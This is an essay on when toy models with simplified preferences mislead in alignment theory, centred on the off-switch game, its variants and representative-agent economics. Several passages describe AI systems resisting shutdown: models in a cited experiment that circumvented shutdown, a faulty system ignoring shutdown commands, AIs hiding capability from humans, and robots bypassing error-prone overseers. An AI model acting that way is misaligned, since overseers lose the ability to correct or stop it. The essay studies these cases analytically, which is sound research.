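# Toy models with simplified preferences in alignment theory: when they mislead and when they are justified

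## What is a toy model, and how does it simplify preferences?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. Much of alignment theory uses toy models, which are very simple, highly idealized models that researchers build to study one mechanism or possibility rather than reproduce a real system in detail. A typical toy model contains one person and one AI system, or a population whose members all want the same thing. Real people disagree, change their minds and care about one another, so it is often unclear how much of a toy model's result would hold for them.

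On 2 March 2023 the psychologist Geoffrey Miller posted a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Miller asked whether anyone had done serious game-theoretic modelling of alignment among many different AI systems, billions of individuals and millions of human groups, all with different values. (Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.) Miller also asked whether these parties could reach a Pareto-efficient equilibrium, a stable outcome in which no party could do better without another doing worse, or whether someone had proved that they could not. One commenter pointed to the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which support work on conflict and cooperation among AI systems. The commenter knew of toy models but of no realistic ones that tried to capture likely preferences,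 and allowed that some might exist.

The gap has since narrowed but not closed. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, still describe two-player games as the most common way to formalize alignment problems. Shallow Review's *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an entry in an overview of AI safety research, estimates that about ten full-time researchers work on that topic.

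### The basic terms

Dividing the distance to a town by an average speed is a toy model of a car journey, and it is accurate enough for deciding whether to leave before lunch. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) describes toy models as strongly idealized models that contain only a few causes and are about some phenomenon in the world. There is no sharp boundary between toy models and other models, since simplicity and idealization both come in degrees.

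Preferences are how a person or an AI system ranks possible outcomes. For example, Ana would rather eat Thai food than pizza. For an AI system, the word doesn't have to refer to anything felt. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) uses it to summarize what AI systems reliably do.

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers, so it also expresses how strong the preference is. Ana gives Thai food 10 and pizza 0, while her friends Ben and Carla each give pizza 6 and Thai food 5. A preference distribution states how common each possible set of preferences is in a population. Among these three friends, one has Ana's preferences and two have Ben's.

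Aggregation turns many people's preferences into one ranking, score or decision, as a vote on the restaurant does. Different methods can give different results. If the three friends take a majority vote, they go out for pizza, two to one. If they add up their numbers, they go to the Thai restaurant, 20 to 12. Adding assumes that a point means the same for Ana as for Ben, which the definition of a utility function doesn't ensure. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of such methods. Halpern (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, places training on human feedback within this field because the training compresses many people's judgments into a single score.

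### Leaving things out and assuming things that are false

*Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology* (Godfrey-Smith, 2006) distinguishes abstraction, which leaves out details, from idealization, which deliberately includes something false. For example, a description of a car journey that omits the car's colour is incomplete but true, while one in which the car never slows down is false. All description involves some abstraction, but idealization is a choice.

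Godfrey-Smith points out that someone who wants to leave friction out of an equation usually has to imagine a world without friction. Similarly, a modeller who writes down one utility function for "the human" may intend only to set disagreement aside, but the equations then describe a world without disagreement.

A modeller can mean different things by such a false assumption. Mäki (2019), in *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions*, takes the example of an economy with no imports or exports. An economist who assumes this may mean that foreign trade is too small to matter for the purpose, that the model applies only to countries with almost no trade, that the mathematics would otherwise be too hard, or that a later version will put trade back in. A model with one human leaves out disagreement between people, and this omission can be read in the same four ways. Each reading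 needs a different defence. Surveys can help to show whether disagreement is negligible. Mathematical difficulty may well explain why a modeller left disagreement out, but it gives no reason to expect the result to hold where people disagree.

Godfrey-Smith also describes a characteristic mistake in which scientists pretend that some feature of a system does not exist, succeed with the resulting compact description, and infer that there was nothing more to the system.

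### Five simplifications

Some of these simplifications are also common outside toy models. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers, collected by following citations to four influential works. Of these papers, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used utility maximization in some form, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values the AI should follow. Another 53% figure, for papers that treated values as static, deserves little weight because two readers of the same paper agreed on that item only 51% of the time.

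The assumption that everyone is alike is called homogeneous preferences. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026), a mathematical study of populations choosing between two options, defines it as the case where the preference distribution contains a single value. Training on human feedback makes a similar assumption when it fits one score to comparisons from many people. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), a model trained this way does not necessarily rank options by their average utility. For example, if each of the three friends reports only which meal they prefer, pizza wins two comparisons out of three, and the data don't include the strength of Ana's preference.

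Fixed preferences do not change during the period modelled, even in response to the AI system's own actions. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a well-known model with one human and one robot, makes this assumption. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) describes both players as earning their reward from the human's reward function, which the robot does not know at the start. The robot has to find out what the human wants, and the model leaves out the possibility that it could make this easier by changing what the human wants.

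Stylized preferences have a mathematical form chosen for convenience rather than based on measurement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) applies some results from linear social choice to alignment. In linear social choice, a person's utility for an option is a weighted sum of the option's features. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also implies that each additional unit of a feature adds the same utility, so someone who likes detailed answers would value the fortieth paragraph of detail as much as the second.

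A modeller who does not know what an AI system wants may draw its preferences at random. One part of Mohseni's paper draws capability and alignment independently, so a very capable AI is as likely to be well aligned as a weak one. If humans would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such AIs are not too common, and hiding is easy enough, then every highly capable AI hides its capability, whether or not it is aligned. Mohseni concludes that concealment is not evidence of misalignment. This conclusion depends largely on the independent draw. If capable AIs were more often misaligned than weak ones, catching an AI hiding its capability would be some evidence of misalignment, because it would show that the AI was capable.

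Finally, some toy models assume that players care only about their own payoff. This assumption is old. Mäki quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote that political economy treats man "solely as a being who desires to possess wealth", with allowances for laziness and the love of luxury. In Mohseni's model, α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the AI gives to the human payoff relative to its own goal. Several of the results assume that α is 0, which means the AI hands over resources only in exchange for what humans supply.

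### Four kinds of conclusion

How much harm a simplification does depends on what the modeller concludes from the model. A model may show that something can happen, that something cannot be guaranteed, that a mechanism pushes in a certain direction, or that something will happen with a certain frequency. These conclusions require very different degrees of realism.

One coherent example is enough to show that something can happen. Mohseni gives one against the hope that dealings with AI must benefit humans because both sides have to agree to them. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if the talks failed, which can be less than it had before. Suppose humans had 100 before AI and would be left with 80 if talks failed, because the AI can outbid them for land and energy. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power can then offer 81, so long as that keeps humans doing whatever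 the AI needs from them. Humans accept without a fight and end up 19 worse off than if they had never met the AI. Pointing out that humanity is not a single party with a single payoff does not refute the example, because a critic would have to show that differences among people always prevent such a bargain. The example must still fit the known facts about people and AI systems, since Mäki is right that bare logical possibility does not make a scenario worth examining.

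*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) comes closer than most to the setting Miller had in mind, in which many users with different preferences choose among many AI providers, each with its own aims. It extends the model in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), which has a single user. In the single-user model, competition among misaligned AIs can serve the user about as well as a perfectly aligned AI would, if some weighted average of the AIs' utility functions comes close to the user's own. With many users, a related condition guarantees this protection for all of them if providers can tailor their models to each person, but not if each provider must offer everyone the same model.

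The counterexample has two users who want to learn the same fact. A provider gains a little if one user acts on the truth, but gains more if the other does nothing. Anything that informs one user informs both, so providers do better when both users stay uninformed, and neither provider gains by being the only one to reveal the fact. This refutes the guarantee even if no real market looks like the counterexample, but it isn't evidence that real providers will stay silent. The conditions of the guarantee are what need to be realistic. If every real market has some feature that the counterexample lacks, adding that feature as a condition may restore the protection. Collina and colleagues restore it when each provider's utility is close to a weighted sum of its users' utilities and providers can reveal everything they know.

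Unrealistic assumptions can strengthen a negative result. Nayebi asks how many messages people and AI systems must exchange before they roughly agree on the value of a set of objectives. Even if the participants are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power, the minimum number of messages becomes impractically large when there are exponentially many tasks or participants. Less capable participants should not be expected to do better. This limit applies to the general problem, and Nayebi identifies special conditions under which agreement is more feasible.

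A claim about the direction of an effect needs more support, because other forces may push the opposite way. Suppose an AI does not care about humans and would produce a fraction θ of its full output without them. If it leaves them a share x of all resources and they cooperate, it produces 1 − x of its full output, so it gains from the deal only if x is less than 1 − θ. As θ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the most it would give up falls from a half to a tenth. Mohseni proves more generally that, for AIs with any degree of care for humans, the share humans get never rises as the AI becomes more independent of them, other things being equal.

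Other things may not be equal, because the AI may also make resources more productive in human hands. If it makes them s times as productive, humans need only a share of 1/s to live as well as before. If θ is 0.6 and s is 2, humans need half the resources but the AI will give up at most 0.4, so no deal leaves both sides better off. If θ rises to 0.7 and s to 4, humans need only a quarter and the AI will give up almost 0.3, so a deal is possible (if a quarter is also enough to keep them working). Mutual benefit has become possible even though the AI has become more independent. The mechanism works in the model, but predicting which way the outcome will move in the world requires knowing how large the opposing forces are.

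When the AI needs nothing from humans and has all the bargaining power, Mohseni's formula for the alignment required is κ/(κ + m), where κ is what the AI gets from an extra unit of resources and m is what humans get from it at the share that restores their old standard of living. If κ is 10 and m is 0.7, the required alignment is 0.93. If the human payoff is instead measured in units a tenth of the size, m becomes 7 and the required alignment falls to 0.59, even though nothing in the world has changed. Mohseni therefore warns that a figure such as α = 0.9 means nothing without a choice of units.

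To predict how often something will happen, a modeller needs the actual preference distribution, and usually the starting conditions and the way people behave as well. Reutlinger and colleagues observe that most toy models are unsuited to precise quantitative prediction. A frequency calculated from invented preferences applies only to an invented population. Collina and colleagues took a step towards measurement by using OpinionQA, a dataset built from opinion surveys, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers. Weighted combinations of the models' utilities matched those of the groups fairly well, and better as the number of models grew, though some groups were harder to match than others. The stronger condition, which helps when everyone gets the same model, fitted worse, with errors roughly 40% larger. These results are evidence about whether the theorems'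 assumptions are plausible, but estimating how often competition serves users well would also require data on what AI companies want and how users choose among them.

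## What can a toy model establish that a realistic one cannot?

Adding realistic detail to a model often helps predict how often something will happen, but it can make it harder to see why it happens. Reutlinger and colleagues give an example from particle physics. Quantum chromodynamics is the theory of the force that holds quarks together inside particles such as protons. At low energies, physicists can solve its equations only with large computer simulations, which give results without making clear why they come out that way. So physicists also use a toy model, the MIT bag model, in which quarks move freely inside a hard sphere but cannot leave it. They can see roughly what follows from this model without an exact calculation.

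If a simulation had millions of varied users and dozens of AI systems, and some of those systems began to disable their off switches, the modeller would have to work out which of the many settings caused this. A model with one human and one AI system has only a few assumptions to vary. The modeller may also be able to prove that a result holds in every case the model covers, while a simulation covers only the cases that someone has run. When a general claim is false, a small model can provide a counterexample simple enough to check by hand.

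The off-switch game, a much-studied toy model of AI shutdown, has all of these advantages. Its later versions also show how much a conclusion can depend on the modeller's assumptions about the human.

### The off-switch game

An AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell asked what would give an AI system a reason to leave its off switch alone.

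Their game has one human and one robot. The robot is considering an action that is worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. The human knows U. The robot knows only how likely each value is, but its goal is to make the human's payoff as high as possible. It has three options:

- Act at once, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Defer, which means telling the human about the plan and waiting. The human then either allows the action, which yields U, or switches the robot off, which yields 0.

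A rational human allows the action when U is positive and otherwise switches the robot off. Deferring is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], where max(U, 0) is the larger of U and 0, and E is the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the probability the robot gives each one. A robot that doesn't defer has to act or switch itself off without knowing U, so the best it can get is max(E[U], 0). Deferring is never worse than this, because the human can choose correctly for each value of U, while the robot has to make one choice for all of them.

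Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting yields 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 0.6 on average, because the human allows the action in the 60% of cases where it helps and stops it in the rest. The robot gains 0.4 by deferring rather than acting, which equals the average harm the human prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is never worse, whatever the distribution of U. If the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, deferring is strictly better than both alternatives. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does best by deferring. Testing thousands of distributions in simulation would not prove the result for all of them.

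The model also isolates the reason for deferring, which is that the human's decision carries information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast the human with lightning that knocks out the robot half the time, whatever the value of U. Waiting would then yield only 0.1, and the robot would do better to act before the lightning could strike. Similarly, a robot already certain that U is +1 would gain nothing by deferring, because it would get 1 either way.

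### Humans who make mistakes

So far we have assumed that the human never presses the switch by mistake. This assumption can't hold everywhere. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Nobody would want the toddler to have an off switch.

Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. When it is good, the human allows it with probability 1 − e, which contributes 0.6(1 − e) to the average. When it is bad, the human allows it by mistake with probability e, which contributes −0.4e. Deferring is then worth

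0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e.

Acting still yields 0.2, so the robot does better to act once e exceeds 0.4.

When the possible gain and loss are equally large, this threshold is the probability that the robot would be wrong if it acted alone, so the robot defers only to a human who makes fewer mistakes than it would. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it will bypass a human who errs more than 5% of the time. The robot's confidence can therefore determine whether it defers to an imperfect human, although it made no difference when the human was perfect.

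A constant error rate is also a simplifying assumption. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−βU)), where β measures how closely the human's choices follow their preferences (it is the reciprocal of the noise parameter in the original paper). If β is 1, the human chooses wrongly 27% of the time when U is +1 or −1, but only 5% of the time when it is +3 or −3. In the example above, deferring then yields 0.33 and still beats acting. If β falls to 0.3, the error rate in that example rises to 43% and the robot acts.

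When the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring, compared with the better of the other two options, is

σ²S − |μ|C.

S is the average rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of the human's knowledge, which is larger when the robot is more uncertain. The second term is the loss that overruling would cause if it happened at random.

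Other ways of describing an irrational human give very different results. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Wängberg and colleagues, an irrational human always makes the worse choice. In the example, e would then be 1 and deferring would lose 0.4 on average. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) call this assumption unrealistic in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which seems right.

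Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn against making the robot underconfident to keep it deferential, because an underconfident robot can't tell which action is worth proposing and so is of little use. In their calculations, the human does best when the robot is as uncertain as the evidence warrants, and excess uncertainty does more harm when the robot has more actions to choose from.

Asking must also place little burden on the human. If answering the robot took time and trouble worth 0.5 to the human, deferring would yield only 0.1 even with a perfect human. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if asking burdens the human at all, a robot that is certain of the human's preferences never defers.

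### A switch holder who disagrees with the group

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that, at the extreme, the human could represent the whole human race and the robot all AI systems together. They leave the effect of adding a second human to future work. A small extension of the example can show what might change.

Suppose the robot serves a group, and U is the value of the action to the group. One member holds the switch and is never mistaken about their own wishes, but with probability d they want the opposite of what is good for the group. They therefore allow a good action with probability 1 − d and a bad one with probability d. By the same arithmetic as for errors, deferring is worth 0.6 − d, and the robot does better to act once d exceeds 0.4.

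Disagreement and error can also combine. If d is 0.3 and the switch holder makes mistakes 25% of the time, their decision is wrong for the group 40% of the time. (The rate is less than 55% because someone who disagrees with the group and then presses the wrong button does what the group wanted.) With either problem alone, deferring would still be the better option, but together they make the robot indifferent between deferring and acting.

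A robot that serves the group thus has the same reason to bypass a clear-headed person with unusual wishes as to bypass a confused one. The remedies differ, though. If a person errs 30% of the time and the errors are independent, asking three times and following the majority lowers the error rate to about 22%, but it does not resolve a disagreement between that person and the group. The illustration also depends on an action having a single value to the group, which is a large assumption about how to combine people's preferences.

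### Faulty goals, private information and incomparable options

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when programmers make a mistake. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the model with one human and one robot on which the off-switch game builds. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, the system's reward function contains a sign error that makes it count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The loss of 50 therefore occurs in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. The other 95% can add at most 1.9, since no outcome is worth more than 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

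Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty system has no reason to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the system to obey, the human can achieve an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe action and shutting the system down if it does something else. But the loss returns if the system can reach its goal without passing the point where the human can give the command. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down also fails, because it then shuts down even when it is working properly.

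Carey's result is compatible with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The theorem applies only if the robot assigns the right probabilities to what the human wants, given its evidence, and a system with a sign error does not. Carey objects that people most need an off switch in this situation, when the other safeguards have failed.

In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), one of the creators of the off-switch game, recalled worrying around 2015 that a robot sent to clean a room wouldn't know to spare a house of cards. Dragan now expects AI systems to know such things, but worries that training will give them the wrong target. The robot in the off-switch game has the right target and lacks knowledge, so a proof about that robot doesn't settle Dragan's newer concern.

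Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, kept the human rational and the goal shared, but gave each player some information that the other lacks. In one of their examples, the robot has some code that may delete the human's unwanted files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

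| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the robot always defers, the human has to decide without knowing the type of code. Running it yields −1 on average with version 1.0 and +2 with version 2.0, so the human allows it only with version 2.0, and the overall average is 1. The players can do better if the robot runs legacy code without asking and requests permission only for modern code. The human then knows that any request is about modern code, and allows the code to run with version 2.0 but not with version 1.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75.

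This one example refutes the claim that a robot with the right goal should always defer to a rational human. Garber and colleagues also prove that the robot can always defer without loss if the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows, or if the robot can report everything it has observed.

Between these extremes, plausible guesses can be wrong. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the robot always defers when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but sometimes acts alone when the human sees the full number. So informing overseers better could make an AI system consult them less. Garber and colleagues leave open whether such cases are common, which a counterexample can't show.

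Benavoli and colleagues changed the human's preferences instead. In an earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot learns about the human's utility function from the human's past choices. As in the original results, the robot never escapes the supervision of a rational human, and it defers to an error-prone human only if it is uncertain about the human's utilities. In 1,000 simulated games in the later paper, a robot that used only a single best estimate of the human's utilities never deferred.

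The later paper covers the case where the human finds some options incomparable. For example, a shop worker may care about both goodwill and cost, and granting a refund may be 2 points better for goodwill and 2 points worse for cost than refusing it. If the worker gives goodwill a weight of 0.55 on one day and 0.45 on another, with the remaining weight on cost, they will grant the refund on the first day and refuse it on the second. A robot that assumes a single utility function will take this reversal for an error. If it also has no uncertainty about the worker's preferences, it will never defer to the worker, even though the worker is rational.

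Benavoli and colleagues prove that letting the human answer that two options are incomparable restores a weaker form of the original result, in which no other option dominates deferring to a rational human. In this case, the conclusion did depend on a simplification of preferences. The same simplification is common in AI training, where people comparing responses usually have to pick a winner.

### Showing how something could work and how it does work

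Reutlinger and colleagues divide toy models into two kinds. An embedded toy model belongs to a well-confirmed theory. Their example is a model of the solar system with only the Sun and one planet, for which Newton's laws yield a roughly elliptical orbit. An autonomous toy model belongs to no such theory. In one example, people have money and no other properties, not even preferences. Two people chosen at random pool their money and split it at random, and the process repeats with others. The resulting income distribution has the same general shape as those in many real economies.

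Real people do not pool their money with strangers, so this model shows at most how such a distribution could arise, which Reutlinger and colleagues call how-possibly understanding. How-actually understanding requires an explanation that is at least approximately true of the real case. They argue that embedded toy models can provide it under certain conditions, and that some autonomous models are better read as showing only what is possible. The difference between embedded and autonomous models matters in practice because an astronomer can use Newton's theory to put the missing planets back and calculate how much they change the orbit, whereas an economist has no comparable theory for working out what would happen to the income model if people had preferences.

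The off-switch game belongs with the autonomous models. It uses the mathematics of expected utility, but nobody has confirmed, in the way astronomers confirmed Newton's laws, that people or trained AI systems behave as expected utility theory describes. The game shows how uncertainty could lead an AI system to leave its off switch enabled, but not whether uncertainty has this effect in existing systems.

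In an experiment that Benavoli and colleagues describe, Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes circumvented the shutdown to finish the work. Most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and normally takes priority, than when it was in the user's message. The off-switch game has only one human and one level of instruction, so it gives no reason to expect this difference. The experiment does not show that overconfidence about human preferences causes models to resist shutdown.

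How-possibly understanding can still be valuable. *Probing Possibilities*, a paper on toy models and similar models, argues that some models deserve credit for teaching us what is possible, even if they match no particular real system. People in AI safety want to prevent some things that have never happened, and how-possibly understanding is often the only kind available for these.

### Credible worlds

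A how-possibly explanation may still leave a reader wondering what it has to do with the real world. The economist Robert Sugden takes up this problem in *Credible Worlds* (2000), where he argues that economists' toy models describe imaginary worlds built by the modeller, rather than simplified versions of the real one. One of his main examples is George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market.

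In Akerlof's imaginary market, cars vary evenly in quality, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its owner. Only the owner knows a car's quality. If the price is 1,000, owners will sell only cars that are worth less than 1,000 to them, so the average car on offer is worth 500 to its owner and 750 to a buyer. No buyer will pay 1,000 for it. The same thing happens at any other price, so no cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

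People do buy used cars, so the result is literally false of the real market. Sugden separates three claims in Akerlof's argument, namely that nearly new cars sell for much less than new ones, that sellers know more than buyers, and that the second fact helps to cause the first. The model supports only the causal claim, by showing an extreme form of the effect in a world simple enough to understand completely. Extending this claim to the real market takes an inductive inference, which is stronger if the imaginary market is credible, meaning that a market like it could have existed. *Introduction on Modeling* quotes Sugden's condition for credibility, which is that the assumptions must fit with one another and with what people know about real causes.

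Sugden admits that this way of arguing can look like pseudo-science. Akerlof counts markets that resemble his model as support for it, but he also counts markets that work well thanks to guarantees or brand names, because these institutions counteract the problem the model describes. Someone could defend the off-switch game the same way, by saying that any AI system that accepts shutdown is suitably uncertain and any that resists is too confident. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure the system's uncertainty separately and see whether it predicts what the system does.

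Nguyen, in *It's not a game* (2019), makes a stronger claim for toy models, arguing that a model can represent its subject accurately without resembling it, provided that people interpret it properly. For example, a metro map may draw a winding line as straight and put distant stations close together. This won't mislead someone who uses the map to find where to change trains, but it will mislead someone who uses it to estimate walking distances. Nguyen concludes that idealized models can distort things without misrepresenting them, and that toy models differ from complex ones mainly in giving up precision for generality.

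By this standard, the off-switch game is accurate if it is read as claiming that a robot with the right goal gains something from a human's better knowledge of that goal, but it would be inaccurate as a forecast of how often AI systems will accept shutdown. Nguyen's view makes toy models easier to defend, but it also makes it more important for modellers to say which reading they intend.

### Assumptions that cannot be called harmless on their own

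Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues against a common defence of idealized models, which is that their accurate parts account for their success while their false parts distort only what is irrelevant. He argues that this defence needs three assumptions which the best scientific models typically fail to meet. The first is that we can separate the relevant features of the real system from the irrelevant ones. The second is that we can separate what the model's accurate parts contribute from what its false parts contribute. The third is that the accurate parts match the relevant features, so that the false parts distort only irrelevant ones. Rice thinks that a model's assumptions usually work together and distort the real system throughout.

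The off-switch game gives some support to this. Rice discusses a test from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it would make little difference to the model's prediction. The game assumes that the human never makes mistakes. If we correct this by giving the human a 10% error rate, a robot that is 60% sure its action is good will still defer, but a robot that is 95% sure will now act alone. Whether the assumption is harmless therefore depends on the robot's confidence.

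Rice holds that a model that is wrong about almost everything can still help to explain something if the same changes make a difference in the model and in the world, even for different reasons. A defender of the off-switch game could point out that a more uncertain robot tolerates more human error before it stops deferring, and that this pattern doesn't depend on the human being perfect. Modellers can look for such patterns by changing the assumptions and seeing which results still hold, which philosophers call robustness analysis. Some don't hold. For example, the natural guess that better-informed humans get more deference fails in the variant with three operating systems.

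The finance economist Paul Pfleiderer has a different worry, that people apply a model's results to the real world, including to policy, without properly checking its assumptions. Pfleiderer calls such a model a chameleon. When a critic objects that the assumptions are unrealistic, the model's defenders answer that it is only a simple exercise for exploring an idea. Once the critic has gone, they go back to citing it as a guide to policy. Pfleiderer recommends comparing a model's assumptions with what people already know about the world before taking its conclusions seriously.

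Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list several of their assumptions that later work should relax. They conclude that AI systems will be safer if designers leave them suitably unsure of their goals, and they expect the core insight to carry over to settings with many humans and many machines. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* concludes more firmly that developers should not build AI systems with machine-learning models that ignore uncertainty, because such systems risk disabling their own off switches.

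It may be good advice to make AI systems uncertain about what humans want, but the off-switch theorem shows only that, within the game, a robot must be uncertain if it is to defer to an error-prone human. Carey's faulty system was uncertain about what the human wanted and still ignored the shutdown command. A regulator who required AI systems to represent uncertainty, then relaxed other requirements because the off-switch problem was supposedly solved, would be applying the game's result to real systems without checking whether its assumptions hold.

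People who make policy without a written model also rely on simplified ideas of how AI systems and people behave, and those ideas are harder to inspect than a toy model. Carey, Garber and Benavoli could each find an assumption that mattered because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had written a game simple enough to analyse. The result that survives their criticisms is narrower than the slogan that uncertain machines accept shutdown. A robot has no reason to disable an off switch controlled by a rational human if it has the human's goal, the right probabilities and no relevant information that the human lacks, and if asking has no drawbacks.

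## When can a whole population be treated as one person?

In the off-switch game, one human stands for everyone, and training on human feedback often fits a single reward model to many users. Economists have used this simplification for much longer. They call the stand-in a representative agent and give it its own preferences and the whole population's income. According to Hartley (1996), in *Retrospectives*, Alfred Marshall invented the idea as a "representative firm", to describe the supply of an industry whose firms differed. Critics objected that it ignored important differences, and economists gave it up. It later returned in macroeconomics, and Hartley argues that the early objections apply to the modern versions too.

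### Parallel straight lines

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when the simplification is exact. At given prices, plot each person's spending on a good against their income. Gorman's condition is that, for every good, these plots are straight lines with the same slope for everyone. The lines may start at different heights, so people can have different tastes. If person i has income mᵢ and spends aᵢ + b·mᵢ on a good, the whole population spends

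(sum of all aᵢ) + b × (total income).

Both aᵢ and b may change with prices, but it makes no difference who has the income.

Suppose Ana spends 10 plus a fifth of her income on restaurant meals, and Ben spends 30 plus a fifth of his. If Ana earns 100 and Ben earns 300, she spends 30 and he spends 90, for a total of 120. If the government moves 50 from Ben to Ana, she spends 40 and he spends 80, and the total is still 120. A single person with an income of 400 who spends 40 plus a fifth of it on restaurant meals would also spend 120, both before and after the transfer.

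Now suppose Ben spends 30 plus only a tenth of his income. Before the transfer the two spend 30 + 60 = 90, and after it they spend 40 + 55 = 95. Their combined income is 400 in both cases, so no rule based only on combined income can give both totals.

Identical preferences do not guarantee the condition either, because people with the same preferences but different incomes can respond differently to an extra dollar. If Ana and Ben each spend nothing on restaurants until their income passes 200, and half of everything above that, they spend a total of 50 when they earn 100 and 300, but nothing when they earn 200 each. Their combined income is 400 in both cases, so they do not behave like one person with that income.

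In *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, Kirman (1992) says that few economists would find such conditions plausible. A representative also exists if each person divides their spending between goods in proportions that don't depend on income and everyone's share of total income never changes, but many policies are meant to change those shares.

### What rational individuals do not guarantee

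One might hope that a population of rational people would behave roughly like one rational person even without Gorman's condition. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that nothing guarantees this. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount of a good that people want minus the amount they already own. If all consumers are rational in the textbook sense, total excess demand must have three properties:

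- It does not jump when prices change slightly.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.
- The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.

Debreu proved that, so long as no price is too close to zero, any pattern of demand with these three properties is the total demand of some group of textbook consumers. The group may choose x when it could have had y, and later choose y when it could have had x, which no textbook consumer would do. Several prices may balance supply and demand, and the market may move away from some of them after a small disturbance. If three prices would balance the market after a new tax, the model doesn't determine which one the tax will lead to.

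A single textbook consumer has none of these problems. Kirman argues that macroeconomists adopted the representative agent for this reason, and so assumed an orderliness that the underlying population may not have. Kirman and Koch found that the same disorder can arise even when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

These theorems show that individual rationality doesn't guarantee an orderly population, but real populations may still be orderly. Diversity can even make a population more orderly than its members. Suppose 100 commuters each take the bus until the fare passes a personal limit. If everyone's limit is 3, raising the fare from 2.90 to 3.10 makes all 100 stop taking it. If the limits are spread evenly between 2 and 4, only about 10 people stop. Kirman describes several theorems in which a wide enough spread of preferences or incomes produces well-behaved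 total demand. One of them, by Jean-Michel Grandmont, doesn't require people to be rational, as long as they stay within their budgets.

### A representative who disagrees with everyone

A representative that reproduces a population's choices can still be a bad guide to what the population wants. Kirman reports an example by Michael Jerison with two people who each receive a fixed share of total income. The representative always buys exactly what the two people buy in total. Yet in one case the representative prefers situation a to situation b while both people prefer b, so a government that relied on the representative's preferences would choose the situation both people like less.

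This can happen because the group never chooses directly between the two outcomes. If the group could have afforded the b goods in situation a, at least one of the two people could have afforded their own share and turned it down, so that person would not prefer b. The representative's ranking of a and b has to come from its choices in other situations, where the goods are divided differently between the two people. Each person cares about their own share, while the representative's preferences depend only on the totals.

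Kirman makes two further objections. First, a policy can change the representative itself. For example, a rule that limits borrowing to buy shares affects only some investors, so a representative fitted to the market before the rule may not fit it afterwards. Second, when a representative-agent model fails a test, economists can't tell whether they were wrong about how people behave or wrong to treat them as one person.

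*Can a Representative-Agent Model Represent a Heterogeneous-Agent Economy?* (An, Chang and Kim, 2008) gives an example of the second problem. It describes a model economy of varied households that could not insure themselves fully or adjust their working hours freely. To produce the same totals, a single household would need a utility function that changed over time or had an implausible shape. An economist who saw only the totals could easily mistake these features for facts about people's preferences, when they came from adding the households together.

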